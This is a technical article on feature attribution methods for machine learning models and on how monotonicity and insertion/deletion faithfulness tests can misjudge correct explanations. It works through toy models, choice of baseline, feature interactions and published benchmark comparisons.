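A convenient way to test whether an attribution rises with a feature's weight is to add a known term, such as 3xᵢ, to the model's output. Moving feature i from its baseline xᵢ′ to xᵢ then adds 3(xᵢ − xᵢ′) more to the output than before, whichever other features are present. The feature's attribution should grow by the same amount under both baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, because both methods are linear in the model. Both therefore pass this test, although they differ when the feature's value rises.

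Young proved that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies strong monotonicity, treats interchangeable players equally and distributes the whole payoff. Lundberg and Lee claimed that equal treatment need not be assumed, because consistency is enough to single out the Shapley value if the attributions also add up to the output and missing features get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted this with a model that multiplies three inputs, each of which is rarely 1 in the data but is 1 in the case to explain. A method that always adds the features in the same order, and credits each with the resulting change in output, satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. It gives the last feature nearly all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature about a third.

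Later works still use the shorter list of conditions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, states that strong monotonicity and a correct total are enough to single out SHAP, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repeats the claim with Lundberg and Lee's three conditions. The fixed-order method is a counterexample to any such list whose consistency condition does not also compare different features with each other. The textbook calls strong monotonicity "very reasonable" but does not consider it crucial.

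Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests when outputs are averaged over absent features, because it applies to the average outputs v(S), which depend on the data as well as the model. Suppose a lender has three equally common incomes, 30, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, and awards 2 points per thousand. The average income is 53.3, so an applicant with 60 gets a SHAP value of +13.3 for income. The lender then adds a bonus of 5 points for every thousand above 60. The model relies on income at least as much as before at every value, but this applicant's SHAP value falls to −3.3, because the bonus goes only to applicants with 70 and raises the average score. Consistency still holds, since income's increment over the average fell for this applicant. With a fixed baseline income of 50, the attribution would stay at +20. Sundararajan and Najmi note that methods based on expected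 outputs can fail a version of strong monotonicity stated for the model itself, even with independent features.

### Fever, cough and a reordered tree

The best-known failure of consistency concerns decision trees, which split cases on one feature after another. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough. Model A outputs 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to this whenever the patient has a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20 for Model A and 25 for Model B. Cough matters more in Model B, and fever has the same effect in both.

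Many software packages rank features by gain, the total reduction in prediction error from the splits on a feature. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses mean squared error as the measure in an earlier version of the example. Model A splits on fever first, which reduces the error from 1,200 to 800, and then on cough, which reduces it to zero. The gains are therefore 400 for fever and 800 for cough. Model B splits on cough first and then on fever. The split on cough reduces the error from 1,425 to 800, so cough's gain is only 625.

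The table gives this and five other measures, all calculated from the outputs above. To explain one prediction, the Saabas method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in average output. Permutation importance is the average rise in squared error after shuffling a feature's values among patients. The Saabas and single-patient SHAP figures are for a patient with both symptoms.

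| Measure | Cough, Model A | Cough, Model B | Fever, Model A | Fever, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of splits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Saabas, one patient | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| SHAP, one patient | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Average absolute SHAP | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The top three measures fall for cough and double for fever. The bottom three rise for cough and stay the same for fever, which matches the change in the model.

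The drop comes from the order of the splits. In Model B, cough reduces the error more than fever as a first split (625 against 400), so training moves it to the top of the tree. A feature at the top gets less credit for a joint effect, because most of that effect appears only at the split below. If fever had stayed at the top of Model B with the same outputs, cough's gain would have been 1,025 and its Saabas value 45, both higher than in Model A. Gain can therefore give a feature different importances in two trees that make identical predictions for every patient.

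Deeper trees make this bias worse. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows this with trees that require several conditions at once, where all the features should get equal credit. If a tree outputs 80 only when three equally common symptoms are all present, the average output along the path rises from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80. The Saabas values are these increases, 10, 20 and 40 from the top of the tree down, while SHAP gives each symptom 23.3.

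Lundberg and colleagues also showed Model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. An equal split was the most common answer, and the Saabas split was the least common of the three reported. This suggests that the equal split is plausible, but the case against gain and Saabas is mathematical. Both measures fall for cough even though its contribution to the output has grown.

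## How a correct explanation can fail

In an additive model, a correct attribution fails the pass-or-fail test only if some feature lowers the output. When features interact, it can also fail because no ranking does well, or because a wrong one does better. Three small models show how this happens. Each has inputs x, y and z that go from 0 at the baseline to 1, and z adds 0.3 regardless of x and y.

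- xy + 0.3z needs both x and y, like the tree that predicts risk only when a patient has fever and cough.
- max(x, y) + 0.3z needs only one of the two, like a news classifier for which either "coup" or "guinea" is enough.
- x + y − 2xy + 0.3z responds when exactly one of x and y is present, a pattern called exclusive or. A fraud model might work this way if x is a foreign billing address and y a foreign delivery address, because a mismatch is suspicious.

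Since x and y are interchangeable, only the position of z in a ranking matters. The table gives the increments and the growing-increments score for each position.

| When z is restored | xy + 0.3z | max(x, y) + 0.3z | x + y − 2xy + 0.3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (rated least important) | 0.3, 0, 1: score 0.5 | 0.3, 1, 0: score 0.5 | 0.3, 1, −1: score 1 |
| Between x and y | 0, 0.3, 1: score 1 | 1, 0.3, 0: score 0 | 1, 0.3, −1: score 0.5 |
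| Last (rated most important) | 0, 1, 0.3: score 0.5 | 1, 0, 0.3: score 0.5 | 1, −1, 0.3: score 0.5 |
| Shapley values of x, y, z | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 |

For the product, the Shapley values put z first. The next feature adds nothing, because the feature it is multiplied by is still missing, and the last one adds 1. The score is 0.5. A ranking that rates x lowest and y highest scores 1, although x and y play the same role in the model. The pass-or-fail test can't distinguish the two rankings, because every order passes.

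For the maximum, the correct order also scores 0.5, which is the highest possible score, even though random weights would score 0.5 in an additive model. A ranking that rates z as the most important input scores 0.5 too.

With exclusive or, restoring the second of x and y lowers the output by 1, whichever order is used, so every ranking fails the pass-or-fail test. The version that restores only positively rated features passes the correct attribution, because it restores z and stops. It never restores x or y, the two features that can change the output most. The growing-increments test gives its perfect score to the ranking that gets z wrong.

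### One order, one increment per feature

A feature's Shapley value averages 2ⁿ⁻¹ increments, but a test that adds features in one order measures only one of them, as Hama, Mase and Owen point out in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022). One increment is enough in an additive model, because all of a feature's increments are the same. In the product model, x has an increment of 0 without y and 1 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.5, which no single order produces.

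Averaging the increments over many orders would solve this, but that average is the Shapley value, so the test would compare Shapley values with Shapley values.

Insertion curves, which restore the most important feature first, have the same weakness. Hama and colleagues show that an interaction affects the curve only once its last member is restored. The area under the curve is therefore larger when the members of a joint bonus are all near the front of the ranking, or when one member of a joint penalty is near the back. The maximum has a joint penalty, the −xy term in max(x, y) = x + y − xy, which holds when the inputs are 0 or 1. The Shapley order x, y, z gives an area of 0.88. Moving y to the end raises the area to 0.98, even though y has a larger Shapley value than z. Hama and colleagues don't regard this as an error in either the Shapley value or the insertion area, since the two are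 defined differently.

Interactions also change the average score of random rankings. The product and the maximum both go from 0 to 1.3, and random rankings would average 0.65 in an additive model with those end points. They average 0.43 for the product and 0.87 for the maximum, so a random ranking for the maximum usually scores higher than the best ranking for the product (0.55). Hama and colleagues correct for this by measuring each curve against the straight line between its end points and adding the results for insertion and deletion. This sum averages zero for random rankings, with or without interactions.

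Part of the problem is the attribution rather than the test, because one number per feature cannot reproduce a product of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures this with an insertion error, defined for each set of features as the absolute difference between the change in output when those features are inserted and the sum of their attributions. If x and y have attributions a and b, the errors for the term xy are |a| for x alone, |b| for y alone and |1 − a − b| for both together. These add up to at least 1, whatever a and b are. Shapley values give errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while attributions of zero give 0, 0 and 1.

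You et al. prove lower bounds for larger polynomials and calculate that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. This growth is less severe than it sounds because the total covers every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature.

### Does a single importance map assume monotonicity?

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use "monotonicity" for yet another property. For each number k, the best set is the k features that by themselves give the highest output. A model is monotonic in their sense if each best set contains the one before it. They prove that for such a model, the ranking with the largest area under the insertion curve picks out the best set at every size. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a neural network to produce importance maps with good insertion and deletion curves.

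They call the assumption that the best feature sets are nested "arguably unrealistic" for many real models, and Ra-NEM can run without it. But they also argue that everyone who shows a single importance map has already made this assumption. A map ranks the features in one order, so its top two always include its top one. If the best sets weren't nested, an accurate explanation would need a different map for each set size k.

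In the product model, the best sets are not nested. The best single feature is z, with an output of 0.3, but the best pair is x and y, with an output of 1, so no ranking can match both. The other two models have nested best sets (x, then x and z, then all three), but this doesn't fix the earlier tests. Every ranking fails the pass-or-fail test with exclusive or, and for the maximum, the nested sets put x first and y last although the two are identical.

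Showing one map commits a developer to nesting if the map is supposed to mean "these are the k features to keep". People often read heatmaps that way, and insertion curves score them that way. A Shapley value instead measures how much each feature adds on average. The values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 are exactly right for the product model, even though x alone is worth less than z alone.

Møller and colleagues also derive nesting from additive feature attribution, the approach behind SHAP and LIME. The derivation works if the model is additive, since the best k features are then the k with the largest contributions. But SHAP and LIME produce additive explanations of models that usually aren't additive. The product model has a correct additive explanation, with contributions that sum to 1.3 as they should, but its best feature sets aren't nested.

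### When the baseline decides the result

A correct attribution can fail even without interactions. The lender's second applicant has an income of 60, 8 years of history and no missed payments. Under the original additive rule, the correct attributions are +20, +30 and +40 when measured against the average applicant, but +120, +80 and 0 when measured against zeros. The growing-increments test can use either baseline.

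| Attribution | Tested from the average applicant | Tested from zeros |
|---|---|---|
| +20, +30, +40 (against the average) | 20, 30, 40: score 1 | 120, 80, 0: score 0 |
| +120, +80, 0 (against zeros) | 40, 30, 20: score 0 | 0, 80, 120: score 1 |

Both attributions are exact, but each gets a perfect score when tested from its own baseline and zero when tested from the other. A toolkit that computes SHAP values against average data and then tests them from a vector of zeros can therefore fail a correct attribution. The pass-or-fail result can also change with the baseline. If this applicant's income were 40, restoring it would lower the model's score from the average baseline and raise it from zeros, so the same attribution would fail from the average baseline and pass from zeros.

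Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result about whole methods. In a linear model, replacing feature i with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient times input and integrated gradients both give the best removal order. If the tester instead adds uniform random noise between 0 and 1, the expected change is half the weight, whatever the feature's value. The best order then depends only on the gradients, and they find that saliency is optimal, as is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The choice of baseline therefore determines which methods score best, regardless of the model's weights.

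In a test of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images with the network ResNet-50, the ranking by deletion score changed markedly from one baseline to the next.

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) examines how far a determined researcher could exploit this. The table shows areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) for images of handwritten digits. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back through the network layer by layer, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from samples. The columns differ only in what replaces the removed pixels.

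| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Saliency ranks first when pixels are replaced with noise, but LRP does when they are blurred. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of replacement, group size and normalisation, all common in the literature. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet photographs they couldn't, and saliency had the lowest score in every comparison they report.

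Some of the larger swings in the scores seem to come from how the area was calculated. One set of digit scores is close to half the original values (12.07, 9.72 and 11.53), and another is close to double. This would happen if the area were a plain sum over the steps and the number of steps changed. Such a change would affect the scores but not the order of the methods, so the reversal in the table still holds.

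As a remedy, they rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it requires 18 evaluations instead of one, and someone still has to choose which settings to include.

Møller and colleagues found more stable results on the image network ConvNeXt, where changing the baseline changed the scores of three methods but not their ranking. The scores are the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. RISE rates pixels by hiding random parts of the image.

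| Baseline | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM's lead is unsurprising because its training used the same three replacements. RISE's consistent lead over integrated gradients is more informative, though it is only 0.038 with blurring.

### Groups, ties, scales and tiny falls

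One reason to change pixels in groups is speed. Another, given in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), is that removing one pixel is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully. But grouping can hide a fall in the output. If x and y are added at the same time in the exclusive-or model, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 0.3, so an attribution that failed when they were added one at a time now passes.

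The effect of the baseline also depends on group size. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment of an image with its own average colour hid less from the model than painting all the segments one fixed colour, and that the gap widened as the segments became smaller. A small patch of sky, for example, is nearly uniform, so filling it with its average colour barely changes it.

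Ties matter when the tied features interact with one another or with their neighbours. Suppose z adds 0.5 in the product model instead of 0.3. All three Shapley values are then 0.5, and software that breaks ties by column order restores x, y and z in that order. The increments are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Swapping the last two columns changes the increments to 0, 0.5 and 1, and the score to 1. Averaging the score over all the ways to break the tie gives a fairer figure of 0.67.

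The choice between a raw score and a probability can matter just as much. Take a logistic model in which three features add 1, 1.5 and 2 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 0.50. On the log-odds scale, the correct order gives growing increments and scores 1. On the probability scale, the output rises to 0.73, 0.92 and 0.99, so the increments shrink from 0.23 to 0.19 and 0.06, and the score is 0. Every other order also scores 0, because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. Insertion curves are safer here because, as Hama and colleagues prove, the Shapley order still gives the largest area for any increasing function of an additive model.

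When a network computes a separate raw score for each class, even the pass-or-fail result can depend on whether the test uses raw scores or probabilities. If restoring a feature raises the raw score for "cat" by 1 and the raw score for "dog" by 2, the probability of "cat" can fall from 0.50 to 0.27. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) computes explanations from raw scores but evaluates them on probabilities, and describes this as common practice.

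A third option is to record only whether the predicted class changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for language models, changing 5 percent of the tokens at each of 20 steps. With two classes, this measure ignores a drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 but records one from 0.55 to 0.45. According to the paper, this could remove the advantage of Value Zeroing, which should in theory be unbeatable on probabilities because it measures the effect of zeroing each token. The maximum is a counterexample to that theory. Zeroing x or y alone changes nothing, so a method of this kind would remove z first, and the deletion curve would fall more slowly than if x and y were removed first.

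Finally, a correct attribution can fail because of rounding. Computers typically store a network's outputs to about seven digits, and the last digit of a probability near 1 can drop for reasons unrelated to the features. One such drop in 224 steps fails the attribution. The test can ignore drops smaller than some tolerance, but with a tolerance of 0.001 per step, an attribution could still pass if the probability fell steadily by a total of 0.22 over 224 steps. Comparing each output with the highest one so far, instead of the previous one, prevents this.

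Rounding errors affect the growing-increments test more because it counts ties as successes. In the earlier loan model with 25 unused features out of 30, a perfect ranking scores 1, and 24 of its successful pairs are ties between zeros. If rounding turns those zeros into tiny random numbers, about half of the 24 pairs fail and the score drops to about 0.59. Rounding the increments before comparing them restores the ties.

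### Inputs the model never saw

Most inputs in these tests have some features at their real values and the rest at the baseline. A photograph that is two-thirds black, or an applicant with a high income and zeros everywhere else, may resemble nothing in the training data. Training does not directly constrain the model's output on such inputs.

If two features a and b are equal in every training case, the models (a + b)/2 and 2a − b make identical predictions on all the data. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), every ranking passes the pass-or-fail test for the first model, but every ranking fails for the second because restoring b lowers the output by 1. The correct attributions also differ, at 0.5 and 0.5 for the first model and 2 and −1 for the second. The test is right about both models, but it detects a difference that would never show up in use. That difference matters to an engineer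 who worries about strange inputs, but hardly at all to an applicant who wants to understand a decision.

To find out how much a test relies on unfamiliar images, Picard and colleagues measured the distance between each altered image and the nearest normal one in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images, because deletion starts from the real photograph.

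They also found that insertion ranks methods much more consistently across baselines than deletion does. This would normally count in insertion's favour, but they attribute it to insertion rewarding whichever method gets the network back to recognisable images in the fewest steps. The pass-or-fail and growing-increments tests also start from the baseline, and they add the least important features first, so their images probably stay unfamiliar to the network for even longer.

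A network can also make a confident prediction from an image with no content. Picard and colleagues found that, for most of their baselines, the model confidently predicted some class from an image containing only the baseline. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) likewise reports that entirely black inputs can produce high confidence. Partial images can also mislead a model. Hama and colleagues recount that the inventors of the insertion curve started from a blurred photograph because restoring an oval patch of pixels on a grey background may make a classifier predict a balloon. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random case to a comparison of attribution methods and traced part of the fall in output to pixels becoming isolated from their neighbours, separately from any loss of information.

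### Remedies and what they cost

**Choosing a better baseline.** Picard and colleagues compared 11 baselines and found that those that removed the most information also pushed the images furthest from the normal range. They instead generate an image for which the network's last hidden layer outputs zero, which leaves no information for the final classification. This baseline does better on both counts than the existing ones. But each network needs its own baseline, which makes scores harder to compare between networks, and the search for the image may not find the best one.

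For tabular data, a real record can serve as the baseline. Hama and colleagues did this with house prices in Bangalore. For each house, they considered others that differed in at least 12 features, kept the 20 closest, and chose the one with the most different predicted price. Mixing the features of two similar houses is less likely to produce an absurd record, but the result explains only the difference between those two houses' predicted prices.

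Conditional sampling draws absent features from their distribution given the present ones. This keeps the inputs realistic but can credit features that the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) has an example in which the model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), the unused x₂ gets a conditional Shapley value of 0.25, the same as x₁.

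The growing-increments test has the same problem. With independent draws, restoring x₂ and then x₁ gives increments of 0 and 0.5 and a score of 1, while the wrong order scores 0. With conditional draws, the first feature restored reveals the other, so both orders give increments of 0.5 and 0 and score 0. Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent draws are right in principle, because explaining a model means asking what happens when someone changes its inputs. However, independent draws produce the unrealistic hybrids that conditional sampling was meant to avoid.

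For images, the counterpart is a generative model that fills in the removed region. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good attribution highlights the snow, the tester removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. Because the image still contains the evidence the classifier uses, the attribution appears to have failed.

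Another approach is to remove the highest-rated features from every training image, train a new model on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show how this can mislead in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. They altered 70 percent of the pixels in each image of the CIFAR-10 dataset, using either a mask over a central circle containing the object or a mask over the centre and a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both masks removed the object, but the retrained model reached an accuracy of 0.66 with the first and 0.88 with the second, because the second model learned to predict the class from the position of the mask.

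If an attribution method highlights regions with a characteristic shape for each class, those shapes could reveal the class in the same way. Retraining also requires a full training run for every method and every level of removal, and the result applies to a new model rather than the one that needed explaining.

Retraining also doesn't help when features are redundant. If x and y carry the same information and the tester removes x, the new model uses y instead and performs just as well. DFKI's catalogue lists a check for this: the tester removes the top feature, retrains, and compares the new ranking of the remaining features with the old one. A large change in the ranking suggests that another feature has replaced the one removed.

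**Grouping.** If x and y count as one feature, the correct attributions for all three small models pass the pass-or-fail test and score 1 on the growing-increments test. You et al. prove more generally that, for a polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough to bring the insertion error to zero if each group matches the features in one term. Groups that don't match leave an error. In the exclusive-or model, grouping x with z and leaving y alone still fails in either order. A developer rarely knows the right groups beforehand, and a group's attribution doesn't show how its members share the credit.

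Some correct explanations fail because the test interprets them incorrectly. A gradient measures how the score changes as a feature increases. For the applicant with an income of 40, the gradient for income is correctly given as +2, and replacing 40 with the average of 50 raises the score by 20. A test that expects the score to fall when a feature with a positive attribution is replaced by its average will count this as a mistake.

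Directed Prediction Change, the metric that Iselborn and colleagues propose, corrects for this. With aᵢ as the attribution, Δxᵢ as the change in the feature's value and Δf as the resulting change in output, each step contributes

sign(aᵢ) × sign(Δxᵢ) × Δf

For the income of 40, all three parts are positive and the result is +20. For an income of 60, the replacement lowers both the feature and the output, the two minus signs cancel, and the result is again +20. A gradient with the wrong sign would give −20 in both cases. (The paper describes lower values as larger drops, which doesn't match this sign convention, so anyone who writes their own version should first try it on a linear model.)

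The researchers tried 4,744 configurations of seven attribution methods on credit records and images of skin lesions. On linear models, which the gradient describes completely, the gradient scored barely above random numbers with the undirected metric but well above the other methods with the directed one. The researchers also compared the directed metric with Infidelity, which makes small random changes to an input and checks how well the attribution predicts each effect. The directed metric needed 40 runs of the image model instead of 640, and took an average of about ten minutes instead of 82.

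The two metrics did not agree consistently. A good explanation should have low Infidelity and a high score on the directed metric, so the correlation between them should be negative. Across methods other than LIME, it ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. Among LIME's configurations, it was −0.83 and −0.64 for two of the models, but −0.07 for a third and +0.70 for the credit network. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the last two results to outliers and the narrow range of the Infidelity scores, and treat them as evidence for their own metric. They may be right, but a disagreement between two metrics doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

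The new metric suits gradients and similar local methods, and its bias is the opposite of the old one's. On the linear credit model, a Shapley-based method often scored below random numbers, although it correctly describes the difference from the baseline. The metric was less reliable on images, partly because each step changes many pixels at once and their directions can conflict. It also replaces features with a baseline, as the old one did, so the model still receives unfamiliar inputs.

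Interactions between features can also make a correct explanation fail the test. At (1, 1, 1) in the exclusive-or model, the gradients for x and y are both −1. Removing x raises the output by 1, as its gradient predicts. Removing y next lowers the output by 1. The test counts this against y's gradient, even though that gradient is correct at (1, 1, 1).

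## What monotonicity scores show when methods are compared

Researchers mostly use monotonicity scores to choose the best attribution method. Real explanations should at least score higher than random ones, and a ranking is more convincing if it holds across datasets and roughly agrees with other faithfulness metrics. Two large comparisons from 2026 provide evidence on these points. The pass-or-fail test does badly in the one that used it, and the monotonicity correlation mostly ranks methods differently from other metrics.

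### Document models

*DocXEval* compares 13 attribution methods on four transformer models that process documents. BERT and RoBERTa take only the words and their order as input, LiLT adds the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 adds both the layout and an image of the page. Across eight datasets, the models classified documents, labelled the words on forms and receipts, or answered questions about a page. The researchers scored the explanations on 17 metrics, including the pass-or-fail test and the monotonicity correlation.

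The pass-or-fail test returned 0 most of the time. Significance tests put all or nearly all of the 13 methods in a single group, with no significant differences between their scores. For question answering, the researchers had to leave the test out of their correlation analysis because it gave undefined values, which happens when every score is the same.

The researchers attribute this result to noise, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. They restored 1 percent of the features at a time, so each test had about 100 steps. For even half the explanations to pass, the chance of a dip at each step would have to be below 0.7 percent.

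Noise is probably not the only cause of the failures, though. The test restored every feature in order of signed attribution. In an additive model, a correct attribution fails this version of the test whenever any feature lowers the output, and a page with hundreds of words is likely to contain such a feature. For a budget document, integrated gradients gave some words strong positive attributions for their text and negative attributions for their position on the page. If those signs are right, a correct attribution would also have failed.

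The Quantus tutorial had the opposite result, with twenty passes out of twenty. A test can't rank methods if it almost always results in a pass or almost always results in a fail.

*DocXEval* also includes a deletion score, which removes features from most to least important. This is the reverse of the pass-or-fail test, which adds features from least to most important, so the two metrics run the model on the same partial documents apart from a difference in step size. Yet the deletion score correlated strongly with several other faithfulness metrics, and the pass-or-fail test correlated with none. The model outputs did contain useful information, but the pass-or-fail test discards it by checking only whether the output ever dips.

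For the deletion score, the researchers also removed features in three random orders. Reading those curves backwards too would have provided a random control with almost no extra work, by showing how often a random order passes, but the paper doesn't report this.

The monotonicity correlation separated the methods, with Feature Ablation and Occlusion scoring far above the others. The correlation was also much faster to compute, because each altered document can be used to measure the effect on every word's label at once. On forms and receipts, metrics of this kind took 10 to 13 milliseconds per labelled word, compared with about 2.3 seconds for metrics that follow each explanation's order, such as the pass-or-fail test.

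But the monotonicity correlation agreed with only one other faithfulness metric, Faithfulness Estimate, and only weakly. Faithfulness Estimate resets each feature to its baseline and calculates the linear correlation between the attributions and the changes in output. The weak agreement is surprising because the two metrics alter documents in similar ways. *DocXEval* also uses a fixed baseline for the monotonicity correlation, so the correlation's "relative variance" is the squared change in output from one replacement, divided by a constant.

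One likely reason is that the monotonicity correlation uses ranks. A linear correlation depends mostly on the few features with large effects, whereas a rank correlation gives equal weight to the order of the many features with almost no effect. For example, an explanation might rank five important words perfectly and put 95 negligible words in random order. If the negligible words have tiny but unequal effects, the monotonicity correlation averages only 0.14, while the linear correlation can still be close to 1. The same calculation gives 0.42 for the earlier loan model, which has five useful features out of 30.

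### A method that wins by construction

Feature Ablation's lead has a simple explanation. The method resets each feature to its baseline in turn and uses the resulting change in output as the attribution:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i reset)

If the monotonicity correlation resets the features to the same baseline, the loss for feature i is aᵢ². Ranking features by aᵢ² or |aᵢ| gives the same order, so the score is 1 unless all the effects are equal in size. Faithfulness Estimate also gives 1, because it correlates aᵢ with itself. Occlusion does much the same thing with a sliding window. *DocXEval* uses the same baselines for its metrics and methods, but the match is not exact because the monotonicity correlation resets features in small groups.

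A poor explanation can get a perfect score of this kind. For max(x, y) + 0.3z at (1, 1, 1), Feature Ablation gives x and y zero because resetting either one alone does not change the output, but it still gets a monotonicity correlation of 1.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, had the same problem with Faithfulness Estimate. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. They list monotonicity among the common faithfulness metrics but don't compute it or explain why they left it out. They chose Faithfulness Estimate and Selectivity, which they considered well suited to tabular data.

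Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy (measured by F1-score) and averaged the scores within each group. Feature Ablation's averages on Faithfulness Estimate ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. They suspect that Feature Ablation and the metric rely on the same kind of replacement.

Selectivity, a deletion score where lower is better, shows almost no gap between the methods. For models with F1-scores of 70 to 75 percent, on cases that every model got right, the averages were 0.488 for Feature Ablation, 0.495 for LIME and 0.500 for Kernel SHAP. On the same cases, Faithfulness Estimate gave 0.91, 0.20 and 0.45 respectively. Pereira and colleagues consider Selectivity the fairer way to compare Feature Ablation with the other two. The monotonicity correlation would not have made the comparison fairer, because with a fixed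 baseline it favours Feature Ablation in the same way as Faithfulness Estimate.

### Straight lines and generated paths

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) gives the clearest case of the monotonicity correlation disagreeing with other metrics. Several recent methods replace the straight path of integrated gradients with a curved one produced by a generative image model, partly to avoid unnatural images along the path. Kavak and Wachinger tested one such method, Flow-IG, which starts from a noise image that the generator computes from the photograph.

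Flow-IG therefore changes both the baseline and the path. To separate the two effects, they kept the noise image as the baseline and replaced the curve with a straight line. The attributions add up to the same total on both paths, and in an additive model they are identical. The path affects only how credit is divided among interacting features. For the product xy, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a straight line gives each input half the credit, while a path that raises x first and then y gives all of it to y.

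The study used 1,000 images from ImageNet, 1,480 pet photographs and 1,020 flower photographs, with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2. This makes six combinations of dataset and classifier. For the monotonicity correlation, Kavak and Wachinger sorted the 150,528 colour values in each image by attribution, split them into 48 groups, and replaced one group at a time with the dataset's mean colour. (Their code matches Quantus numerically and gives usable scores with this fixed replacement, which suggests that Quantus measures the squared gap rather than the variance.)

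The table counts the combinations in which a paired significance test favoured the first method, showed no difference, or favoured the second. The fourth column gives faithfulness correlation, which resets random sets of features and compares each change in output with the set's total attribution. The two generators are PixelDiT and a diffusion model.

| Comparison | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness Estimate | Monotonicity correlation |
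|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line vs curve, same baseline, PixelDiT | 0 / 4 / 2 | 0 / 4 / 2 | 0 / 5 / 1 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| Straight line vs curve, same baseline, diffusion | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 1 |
| Straight line from random noise vs PixelDiT curve | 4 / 2 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 1 | 2 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| 16 noise baselines vs 16 paths from one baseline | 5 / 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

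With PixelDiT, the monotonicity correlation is higher for the curve than for the straight line in all six combinations, while Faithfulness Estimate shows no difference in any. On the 1,480 pet photographs, the monotonicity correlation is 0.252 for the curve and 0.219 for the straight line with PVT-v2-B2, and 0.251 and 0.213 with ResNet-50. Faithfulness Estimate is 0.502 for the curve and 0.505 for the straight line with PVT-v2-B2, and 0.364 and 0.370 with ResNet-50.

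The metrics give conflicting results in the third row, where the straight line starts from random noise and needs no generator. The straight line scores better on insertion in all six combinations, but the curve scores better on the monotonicity correlation in four, and the straight line in none. A researcher who used only one of these metrics would therefore recommend keeping or dropping the computationally demanding generator depending on which one they chose.

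Kavak and Wachinger conclude that curved paths bring no consistent gain. That is a reasonable reading of the whole table, but the PixelDiT results are more favourable to the curve than this suggests. The curve also scored better than the straight line from the same baseline wherever deletion, insertion or faithfulness correlation differed between them. The metrics agree when the difference between methods is large. Averaging over 16 noise baselines gives a monotonicity correlation of 0.358, compared with 0.230 for averaging over 16 irregular paths from one baseline, and the other four metrics also improve.

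### Better than random, but so are edge detectors

Kavak and Wachinger didn't score random attributions, but with 48 groups these would score 0 on average. The standard deviation would be 0.15 for one image and about 0.004 for the average over 1,480 images. The lowest average in the study is 0.07, for integrated gradients with a black baseline, so every method scores clearly above chance.

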